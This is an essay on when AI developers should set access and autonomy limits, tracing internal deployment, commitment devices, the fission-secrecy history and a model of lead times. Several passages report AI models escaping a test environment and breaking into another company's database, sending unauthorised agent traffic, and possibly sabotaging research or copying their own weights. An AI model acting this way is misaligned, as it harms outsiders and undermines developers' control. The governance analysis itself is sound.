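# Deciding limits on an AI system before a breakthrough, and how much time a developer has to set them

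## What access and autonomy limits are, and when a developer can set them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose AI models by using a cluster of computers to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model can write, program and reason usefully. Most new models are modestly better than their predecessors, and the company keeps most of its rules about who may use them and for what. Occasionally, the improvement is much larger. Suppose a training run with weeks still to go is producing a model clearly stronger than the last, and the company's engineers want to use it tomorrow to write code and run experiments. The company has to decide which engineers may use it, on which machines, and whether it may keep working after they go home. The argument for writing these rules months earlier is that there may be too little time to work them out once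 the model exists.

An access limit is a rule on who may use an AI system, or on which data, tools and networks the system can reach. A company sets an access limit when it gives a new model only to its forty security engineers, or when it lets the model read its code but not its customer database. An autonomy limit is a rule on what the system may do, and for how long, without a person's approval. One such rule might let the model write a change to a program but require an engineer to approve the change before it goes live. Another might stop an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions) after an hour's work until someone has looked at the result.

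A company has many such settings to choose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know: how many employees have access and how senior they are, whether the model runs without human steering for seconds or for days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Its examples of uses a company might prohibit include unsupervised access to customer data and letting the model change its own weights. The effect of an access limit also depends on the autonomy limit, and vice versa. An agent that runs all night on a sealed test machine can do less harm than one that runs for ten minutes with the passwords to the company's servers.

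Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, write that a model with more tools and fewer restrictions can do harder tasks and give its owner a competitive edge, but is harder for its developers to oversee. Companies therefore have reason to fit their limits to the model they have. A breakthrough is a jump in capability large enough that the limits set for the previous model may no longer fit. For example, a rule that lets a model merge its own code whenever the automatic tests pass is sensible if the tests catch its mistakes, but not if the model can write a flaw that passes them. The window for setting a limit is the time between the first sign of a new capability and the point after which that limit no longer works.

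### What a developer can still undo at each stage

During training, the company saves snapshots of the model at intervals, which staff can test or put to work long before the run ends. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for success, so a rule on network access can already restrict what it does. The developer can stop the run, delete a snapshot or cut the training machines off from the internet. But training is hard to reverse, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, because stopping a run leaves weights that a thief can copy, whereas switching off a service ends the risks of its use. Deleting every copy would also remove the risk of theft, if none had already left the company. Few companies would lightly delete a leading system, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop by the estimate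 of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts.

Internal deployment, a company's use of its own model before or without releasing it to others, can begin during development. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) records that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. A developer can close staff accounts and revoke a model's permissions at any time, but undoing the model's work is harder. Engineers will have merged its code, its output may have gone into its successor's training data, and any action that reached a machine outside the company has already happened. The paper warns that sabotage of this research work could compound over time and be hard to detect,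 in which case the developer would not know what to undo.

Restricted release gives access only to a chosen group of outside users. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, to roughly 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. With so few customers, a developer that hosts the model can keep track of each one and cut any of them off. But customers who are cut off keep whatever they have already made with the model, and they still know about any software flaws it found for them.

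At general release, any paying or registered user gets access, though the developer can still reverse this in a narrow sense. Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of their public release to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later Fable was still unavailable, and the Los Angeles Times described a broad group of cybersecurity experts criticising the government's action. Withdrawing a model at this stage stops further use but disrupts customers who have begun to rely on it, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate that it did not have a month before.

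The last stage begins when other developers catch up. A developer's lead is the time between its reaching a capability and the next developer doing so. Once that lead runs out, the developer's limits apply only to its own copies. The change is permanent if one of the newcomers is an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and nobody can withdraw access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can also remove such a model's safeguards more easily and run it where no one monitors them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that this makes precautions before release even more important for the publisher of an open-weight model. A thief who posts stolen weights online creates the same situation without the developer having chosen it.

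### Why internal use is a decision of its own

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI Models Can Be Dangerous Before Public Deployment* that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, which a car still in the factory rarely does. Someone may steal the weights, or the technical secrets needed to build a similar model. Employees may misuse the model in secret. The model may also pursue goals that its developers never intended, for instance by sabotaging research, copying its weights to outside hardware or persuading people to help it. Safety testing of AI models developed around the public launch, but a test just before launch comes too late to prevent these harms. METR still thought such tests necessary, but it asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast a model's abilities before training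 so that they don't build one their safeguards cannot handle.

Theft is a reason to have security in place before training finishes, because a thief can copy weights whether or not any employee uses the model. Delaney and colleagues judge an internally deployed model to be probably no easier to steal than a publicly deployed one, and possibly harder. The case for treating the first day of internal use as a separate decision rests instead on misuse by staff and on the model's own conduct. Harm to outsiders from a model's conduct inside a company was largely a forecast when METR wrote. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database at another company, Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, likened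 this to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight.

Stix and colleagues break the decision into parts. A company chooses who gets the model: all staff, certain teams, or a handful of leaders. Wide access gives more people the chance to misuse the model, but if only a few people have access, hardly anyone is in a position to notice if they misuse it. The company also chooses what the model may read, write and execute, which could include its own weights or the software that monitors it. And it chooses how much work to hand over, from answering an engineer's questions to running whole projects independently. Companies often widen access for outside customers in steps. Stix and colleagues could not establish whether companies do the same for their own staff, but recommended that they should, with tiers of access based on need and a dedicated team to enforce them. They also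 wanted developers to write a system card, which reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, before deploying the model internally.

Much of this was conjecture, as its authors acknowledged, because they had found no public evidence of the permissions that internal models hold. The evidence is still thin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. They also make a point that METR had not stressed, which is that companies use their strongest internal models to build the next ones, so decisions about internal use today affect what the public gets later, and how soon.

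California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers to review their safeguards when they decide to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper observe that neither law defines "extensively". Companies therefore have considerable discretion over when a review is required, and in the opening example, an engineer's request for access tomorrow might not trigger one.

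### One breakthrough, several windows

The window for setting limits on internal use is likely to be the shortest, because staff want to use the model immediately. A rule set after the model has had a month of free access to the company's training code cannot prevent what happened in that month. Part of the window may also pass unnoticed because of detection lag, the time between an event, such as an unauthorised action by a model, and the developer learning of it. This lag can be long. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

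A developer has longer to set limits on release. These limits work until the model, or another as capable, is generally available. The developer controls when it releases its own model but not when rivals release theirs, so holding a model back keeps the capability out of general use only while the developer's lead lasts.

Defenders also have limited time to prepare. If a new model can find unknown flaws in common software, the makers of that software need to fix them before attackers get a model as good. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and, as Delaney and colleagues report, did not plan to make it generally available, on the grounds that its ability to find and exploit such flaws would accelerate attacks on major operating systems and browsers. A release limit of this kind gives defenders more time, but it helps only if they make the repairs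 quickly enough.

Keeping a model inside the company helps with release and defence but makes the internal problem worse, because the strongest model then spends longer where safeguards are often weakest and outside observers fewest. Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep models internal for longer for commercial reasons, to avoid giving rivals a useful tool. The record up to early 2026 shows no steady trend in that direction. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, while the known testing period for GPT-5 is three weeks, though internal use may well have begun earlier. By November 2026 there was also a safety argument for keeping models internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, used more than two dozen sources to describe a debate within both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models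 for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

### Preparing, deciding and binding

People who urge a company to set limits in advance may be asking it to prepare them, decide them or bind itself to them. If the limit is that an agent must stop after an hour, preparing it means putting in place software that halts the agent and that the agent cannot switch off, logs that a person can follow, and someone on duty to read them. Deciding it means choosing the rule, including why the limit is one hour rather than ten, which models it covers, and who may grant an exception. Binding oneself to it means making the rule harder to drop. Rosenbacke and colleagues arrange the ways of doing this as a ladder. A company can publish its arrangements, so that abandoning them would cause some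 embarrassment; it can sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to order a stop; or a legislature can pass a law.

A company may have done one of these and not the others. It can have a working off switch but nobody with the authority to press it, which Rosenbacke and colleagues describe as technical control without institutional control. It can also announce a rule that it has no means of keeping. For example, a company can't reliably keep a promise that its model will never help to build a weapon while users can "jailbreak" the model by wording their requests to get around its refusals. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) called reliable refusal an open problem. Or the company can have both the switch and the rule, and drop the rule when a rival pulls ahead.

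The best-known device for acting early is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined beforehand, at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. In the Carnegie Endowment paper's example, if a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not even keep the model. The wording of the commitment is a decision, but carrying it out takes a good deal of preparation, since someone has to build the secure storage and the tests that detect the ability. How firmly the commitment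 binds depends on who backs it. The companies that have published such policies adopted them voluntarily, though according to the paper, regulators might one day enforce them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) likewise names "advance preparation and pre-commitments" as separate needs.

Some developers prefer iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and setting limits based on what they learn from each step. A developer that does this can wait to choose its rules and commit to them, but it still has to prepare in advance. If it learns from a restricted release that it should pull the model back, it must already have a way to do so.

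Building a logging system a year too early costs a company some money, but a rule chosen a year too early may address the wrong danger, and a company that has committed to it must then either keep the rule or break its commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says policymakers face the same difficulty, which it calls the "evidence dilemma": early measures may prove useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

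## The arguments for and against deciding before the capability exists

A developer that sets its limits early may set the wrong ones. People who still favor setting them early make one or more of four arguments: there will be too little time later, the developer's incentives will have changed, some permissions are hard to take back, and people write fairer rules before they know who will gain from them. These arguments have different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

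### Time to notice, decide and build

A developer that waits for the first sign of a new capability has to notice the sign, decide on a limit and build whatever the limit needs in order to work, such as permission controls, logs and an off switch. If it takes these steps one after another, the limit arrives in time only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to build ≤ window

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company takes 7 days to notice that its new model can break out of a test machine, 5 days to agree on a limit and 60 days to build the controls, or 72 days in all. If the window is 40 days, the limit comes into force 32 days too late. To be on time, the company has to finish 32 days of the building work before the first sign appears. It can do the remaining 28 days of work after managers decide on day 12. If its engineers keep building without waiting for the decision, they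 can start as late as 20 days before the first sign, because the work doesn't stop for those 12 days.

Nobody knows in advance when the first sign will appear, so the company can't schedule its work backward from that date. In practice, it has to build the controls well before it expects to need them and accept that it may never need them.

The answer changes if the controls already exist. Noticing and deciding take 12 days, which leaves 28 to spare, so the company can watch what the model does before it chooses a rule. If the window were 10 days, the company would have to choose the rule in advance as well, so that it needed only the 7 days to notice. If the window were 5 days, it could not even notice in time, and the limit would have to be in force before any sign appeared. These windows are invented, but they show that a shorter window requires the company to settle more in advance. How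 long real windows last is an empirical question.

The argument also assumes that engineers can do the slow part of the work before they see the capability. This is plausible for an off switch, which is useful with almost any model. It is less plausible for a filter that blocks a particular kind of attack, because engineers need to know what the attack looks like to build one.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, makes the same argument about governments. It argues that hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

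### Incentives that change once the model exists

A company with plenty of time may still choose badly if it waits until the model exists. The economics paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that picks the best policy at every moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. This holds even if the government knows exactly what its actions will do and never changes its aims.

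One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses. If people believed the government would never pay for dams, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are there, protecting them will make sense. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. Economists call it time inconsistency when the best plan made at the start is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

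The mathematics needs only two periods. Let π₂ be the policy in the second period, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and S the benefit to society. A policymaker who waits until the second period can no longer affect x₁, and chooses π₂ for its effect on S from then on. The best plan made at the start takes account of one more term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the multiplication sign is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand, and the part in square brackets is how much their behaviour matters. On the flood plain, this term represents the houses that people would not build if they expected no dams. If it is zero, the policymaker loses nothing by waiting. The problem arises because nothing makes later policymakers take account of how their expected choices affected earlier decisions. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness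 is not the cause, because the policymaker who builds the dams has considered the whole future.

An AI developer could find itself in the same position. Suppose it announces that only its security staff will use any model able to break into other companies' networks. If its product teams expect it to relent once such a model exists, they will design next year's products around the model, and the sales staff will promise it to customers. When the model arrives, keeping the rule would mean breaking contracts and wasting a year's work, so relenting would be the better choice for the company. If everyone had believed the company would keep the rule, they would not have made those plans. A rival can also give a developer a reason to relent. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had revised its policy so that it could consider releasing even a model it judged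 a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

The philosopher Jon Elster has studied the related problem of people who expect to be tempted. His standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to Verbeek (2007), Elster defines committing oneself as acting now in a way that leaves one fewer options later. A company does this if it gives an outside body the only key to a model's network access.

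In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) raises a difficulty with self-binding by asking how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. In the story they can trust the earlier one, because he already knows what the song does to sailors. In a company, however, only the later managers have seen the model. A request to loosen a limit might come from commercial temptation or from reassuring test results, and the employees who enforce the limit may be unable to tell which.

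### Permissions that are hard to take back

The argument from irreversibility is that a developer should start with strict limits and relax them as it learns more. The developer can quickly lift an access limit that is too strict, but it cannot undo what people did under a loose one or recall published weights.

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that governments should define which systems are too risky to build at all. A developer may discover in testing that a model is too dangerous to release, but the paper argues that by then the model exists and someone could steal or leak it. It cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. It also notes that further training can remove a model's safety training for as little as 200 dollars, so tests done before a developer publishes a model's weights don't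 cover the modified versions people will use.

Starting with strict limits makes sense if waiting teaches the developer something and does less harm than the mistake it prevents. Critics dispute the second condition because delay can also do permanent harm. For example, Winter and Bullock think regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by keeping dirtier power stations running.

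Rules can also be hard to reverse. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked on the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, later warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote in a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, meaning that governments rarely give up a power once they have it. Clark still wanted governments to monitor AI systems and measure their progress. His warning applies more strongly to early laws than to a company's own limits, which its managers can usually change quickly.

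### Choosing a rule before anyone knows who gains

Two AI developers might agree that whichever of them first builds a model able to find flaws in every web browser must warn the browser makers before selling access. Neither knows which of them the rule will bind, so both have reason to make it fair, just as a child has reason to cut a cake evenly when another child will choose the first piece. Once one developer has the model, it has less reason to agree.

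But leading developers already have a fair idea of who will be first, and a leader may propose a common rule because it would slow the others down. Elster came to take this kind of suspicion seriously. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his book on self-binding, Elster (2000) quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people try only "to bind others". Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view that constitutions are essentially a way for people to bind themselves. He points out that Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, also put wax in his rowers' ears.

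The argument for deciding early may work better inside a company than between companies. A year before a model exists, few teams can tell whether a limit will restrict their own project or someone else's, but they all know in the week the model arrives.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The main objection to setting limits early is that a developer cannot write good rules for a system it has never seen. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know little about the harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

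Opponents of early rules rely on the first half of the dilemma. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act. The United States passed it in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They think the government did better by largely leaving the early Internet alone. They add that it is hard for a government to change course once it has committed to one approach, so a bad early rule tends to last.

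Winter and Bullock also accept the second half of the dilemma, which is a reason to act early. They propose that governments build the ability to regulate now and choose most of the rules later. They want governments to hire experts, obtain information from developers and give regulators flexible powers, and to spend almost without limit on this work. They think even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would be worth the money, given what is at stake. This depends on their assumption that AI could transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. They also admit that their plan involves some prediction, since a government has to guess what expertise it will need.

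How much a company needs to know about a future model depends on the limit it is setting. A company that knows little about the model can still require it to stop after an hour until someone has read the logs. The company needs to know far more to list the biology questions the model should refuse to answer. A broad rule like the first is easier to write early, but it also interrupts a lot of harmless work, which gives staff a reason to remove it.

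### OpenAI's case for learning from each release

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* made the case for learning along the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people can. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when systems that solved toy problems would turn into systems that changed the world. In such a "discontinuous world", all a developer can do is practise for that moment by treating its present systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI had come to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing systems helps with safety.

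OpenAI had argued for gradual release before, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It said that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass laws "while the stakes are relatively low". The argument holds only if each mistake is small enough to recover from and the lessons from one model apply to the next. OpenAI is cautious about the second condition, calling what it learns from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

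In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI says that the best time to act is before risks fully appear, and that it tries to develop safeguards while a danger is still far from deployment. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, in which case it might test them in secure settings or restrict them to trusted users. But it rejects working out the right safeguards from theory alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) cites failures noticed only during internal use as further support for iterative deployment. But OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* allows that the whole field might need to decide whether to slow down as it approaches systems that can improve themselves.

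The most disputed part of the statement was its account of GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but at first withheld it because it feared malicious use, though it gave a few news outlets a demonstration version. It released part of the model six months later and the full model several months after that. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some called the delay a publicity stunt. In 2025 OpenAI presented the delay as an example of the "outsized caution" that suits a discontinuous world.

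Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he considered the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He also feared that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to hold a model back would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

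Brundage also conceded that releasing GPT-2 at once would probably have done no harm, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. But OpenAI did not know that in 2019, he argued, and its caution should be judged on what it knew then. His logic is sound, since a driver who runs a red light and gets home safely has not shown that the light was unnecessary. His account of OpenAI's motives is also a defense of his own work, though the staged release does fit it.

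OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, but it seems to have changed the statement's wording. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the statement as calling the caution over GPT-2 "disproportionate", a word Brundage also quoted. The current version does not contain that word, but its claim about GPT-2 is otherwise much the same.

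Mowshowitz draws a different lesson from GPT-2, which is that releasing the model in stages let OpenAI find out what people would do with it while the company could still change course. Critics in 2019 had wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model immediately. He supports iterative deployment for current models if developers use it partly to learn when to stop, and he thinks a developer can move faster with a model it hosts than with one whose weights it publishes.

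### Sudden jumps and steep curves

Some of this disagreement is about whether capability improves gradually or in jumps. The failures of one model are a good guide to those of the next if the next is only slightly better, but if it is suddenly much better, the developer may have learned about the wrong dangers. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that this described OpenAI, whose new systems could differ considerably from earlier ones. Mowshowitz thinks that there have already been several jumps, and that the most important future ones will be those at which existing safeguards stop working.

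But smooth progress can still be too fast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a reply to OpenAI by one of its researchers. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* points out that forecasters call progress "continuous" when it follows the trend in past data, and that this trend may be very steep. OpenAI itself expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. If such progress is smooth, people can see it coming, but they may not have time to respond.

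Smooth progress helps a developer choose the right limit, but whether it has time to impose that limit depends on how fast the progress is. Suppose the length of task that a company's models can complete unsupervised starts at one hour and doubles every three months, with no jumps, so that anyone can plot the curve. The company's monitoring works for tasks of up to four hours, a length the models reach after six months. If better monitoring takes eight months to build and the company starts today, it will be two months late. Conversely, a company can be prepared for a sudden jump if the model is on a sealed machine and the controls are ready.

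### The attempt to keep nuclear fission secret

Physicists faced a comparable choice in the 1930s, when a few of them saw that their research might lead to an enormously powerful bomb. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently arrived in England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron makes an atom emit more neutrons, which do the same to other atoms. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it "premature" to act until it was too late.

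Leading British physicists thought Leo Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent, and they disliked secrecy in science on principle.

News of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons, reached physicists in New York in January 1939. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. After the news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was more cautious to assume it would work.

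On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris that he might soon send a cable asking him to withhold results. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's team concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea. On 18 March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, as a chain reaction requires. Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia University had found the same thing and, after a long argument, had just agreed to ask their own journal to delay publication. When Fermi heard about the French paper, he saw no point in waiting. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which mattered more.

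Szilard and his friends then put together a workable scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers. Niels Bohr agreed to take part, although he doubted that it would work.

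Joliot's team refused, and Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and the team could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to such an unusual pact, particularly one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose funding for work on nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. On 22 April they published a neutron count high enough for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the war office followed immediately.

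Secrecy worked better in 1940. By that spring physicists in America and Britain were withholding some of the most important findings: that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor, that a reactor could make plutonium, and that enough uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb. At Columbia, George Pegram, a senior physicist, decided to keep the carbon measurement unpublished. German researchers relied on their own incorrect measurement and gave up on graphite, a form of carbon. Nobody can be sure that the American figure would have changed their minds. But the *Physical Review* still printed a 1940 paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on element 93, which decays into plutonium, and Soviet spies later learned a great deal about the British and American projects.

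The failure in 1939 supports the time argument. Szilard had worried about secrecy for years, but he had no agreement in place when fission was discovered, and he needed weeks to organise one. It also supports the argument about incentives. In 1935 nobody had a result to give up by joining his scheme, whereas by March 1939 the French had results, competitors and a possible source of funding. However, physicists also had less reason to believe him in 1935, so rules may be easiest to agree on fairly when few people see a need for them.

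The sceptics can point to the same events. In 1935 Szilard had not yet reached uranium in his search, so he could hardly have said which experiments to keep secret. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and the French were right that nobody would soon build the bomb they imagined, which used tonnes of natural uranium. They had not seriously considered using uranium-235 on its own, and plutonium had not been discovered. By 1940 physicists knew which results mattered and could withhold those without keeping quiet about the whole field. But the war had also begun, which gave them a much stronger reason to cooperate, and they had already told the world in earlier papers that a chain reaction was possible.

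Ord warns that the fission case differs from AI in many ways, including that total war was approaching. Another difference is that Szilard needed every capable laboratory to agree, while an AI developer can restrict its own staff without anyone's permission. The fission case is therefore a better guide to holding back a release while rivals catch up than to limiting internal use.

### Which arguments support preparing, deciding or binding

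Both sides have reasons to favour preparation. The time argument requires it whenever controls take longer to build than the window allows. Winter and Bullock want it because they distrust predictions, and a government that can't tell what is coming needs to be ready for several possibilities. OpenAI's approach also depends on it, because a company that learns something alarming from a release has to be able to respond. The two sides can still disagree about which controls to build and how much to spend on ones that may turn out to be useless.

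The case for deciding in advance is narrower. Lack of time supports it only if noticing the capability and deciding on limits would alone use up the time available. Because some decisions can't be reversed, a developer has reason to decide early to start with strict limits, especially before publishing a model's weights. The staged release of GPT-2 shows that a company can do this and still learn from each stage. Choosing a rule before any team has a product that depends on it also helps keep the choice impartial. Collingridge's dilemma counts against deciding the details early, but less against setting broad rules on who gets access first or how long an agent may run.

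The main argument for binding is about incentives. If product teams expect the company to abandon its rule, they will plan as though the rule did not exist, however early the company chose it. Impartiality also supports binding, because whichever developer gets ahead will have the most to gain from dropping a fair rule. Irreversibility supports binding only for steps that nobody can undo, since a firm commitment is itself hard to reverse. Collingridge's dilemma and Pelc's question count against binding, because they leave open the possibility that later decision-makers know better.

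A company can answer part of that objection by binding itself to a procedure instead of a fixed limit. It might allow a limit to be relaxed only by people with no stake in the launch, and only after tests the company named in advance. The company could then respond to what it learns about the model, but a rival's release would not be enough to change the limit. The procedure itself would still need protection, since developers have loosened some of their published commitments.

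## What models and expert estimates say about the length of the window

Several researchers have tried to estimate the length of the window, which the earlier worked example simply assumed was 40 days. They consider a developer or country that is ahead of its rivals and expects its next models to be more dangerous than its current ones. Waiting gives it time for safety research, but also lets rivals catch up, and the model it already runs stays dangerous in the meantime. How long it can wait depends on its lead, how quickly its AI speeds up its research, and how long the safety work takes.

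*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) centers on a comparison between the future danger that a month of delay removes and the danger of running the present model for another month. The delay is worthwhile if the first danger is greater. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, credits this comparison to Damon Binder, who published it in 2021, and to a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Gan adds a limit on how long the delay can last and treats the usefulness of safety research as unknown.

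### Turning a lead into a deadline

Gan's model covers the months between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Throughout, a lab divides its computing power, or compute, between serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is, roughly, the chance per month that this happens:

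hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the lab's best model, h(F) is the hazard of running a model that capable, k(F) is the hazard of advancing to a stronger one, and S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A lab that moves slowly still has to take every step, and it runs each model for longer, so delay generally makes the lab safer only if it learns more about safety in the meantime.

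A regulator wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling. It also wants to promise that no model will arrive more than a set number of months late, because a rival would then overtake the lab. That number of months stands for the lead. Both promises can hold only if:

safety knowledge needed ÷ most the lab can learn in a month ≤ months at full speed + lead

Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. To bring the hazard down to the ceiling, the lab needs 4.05 units of safety knowledge, the natural logarithm of 57. If it put all its compute into safety research, it would learn about 0.236 units a month and need 17.2 months. It has 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus a 12-month lead. But the learning rate is a guess. If safety research works only 57 per cent as well as Gan assumes,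 the lab needs all 30 months. If it works any less well, no rule can meet both the hazard ceiling and the 30-month limit.

The first row below is Gan's scenario. Each of the other rows puts one different value into the same formula.

| Case | Months of learning needed | Months available | Lowest workable productivity, as a share of Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 17.2 | 30 | 57% |
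| Lead of 6 months instead of 12 | 17.2 | 24 | 72% |
| No lead | 17.2 | 18 | 95% |
| Full-speed development in 9 months instead of 18 | 17.2 | 21 | 82% |
| Ceiling half as high | 20.1 | 30 | 67% |

Halving the lead less than doubles the difficulty, because the lab also has the 18 months that development takes. But the formula overstates how much the lab can learn, because it assumes the lab learns at top speed for the whole period, which would leave no compute for building the models.

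### Where the twelve-month lead comes from

Gan's figure for the United States' lead over China comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published in August 2026. The group put the lead at the time at about four to eight months. It said much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the group estimated that they would need about a year to catch up. The group spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals and gave no data or calculation for either estimate. Observed gaps between the releases of comparable models are better evidence.

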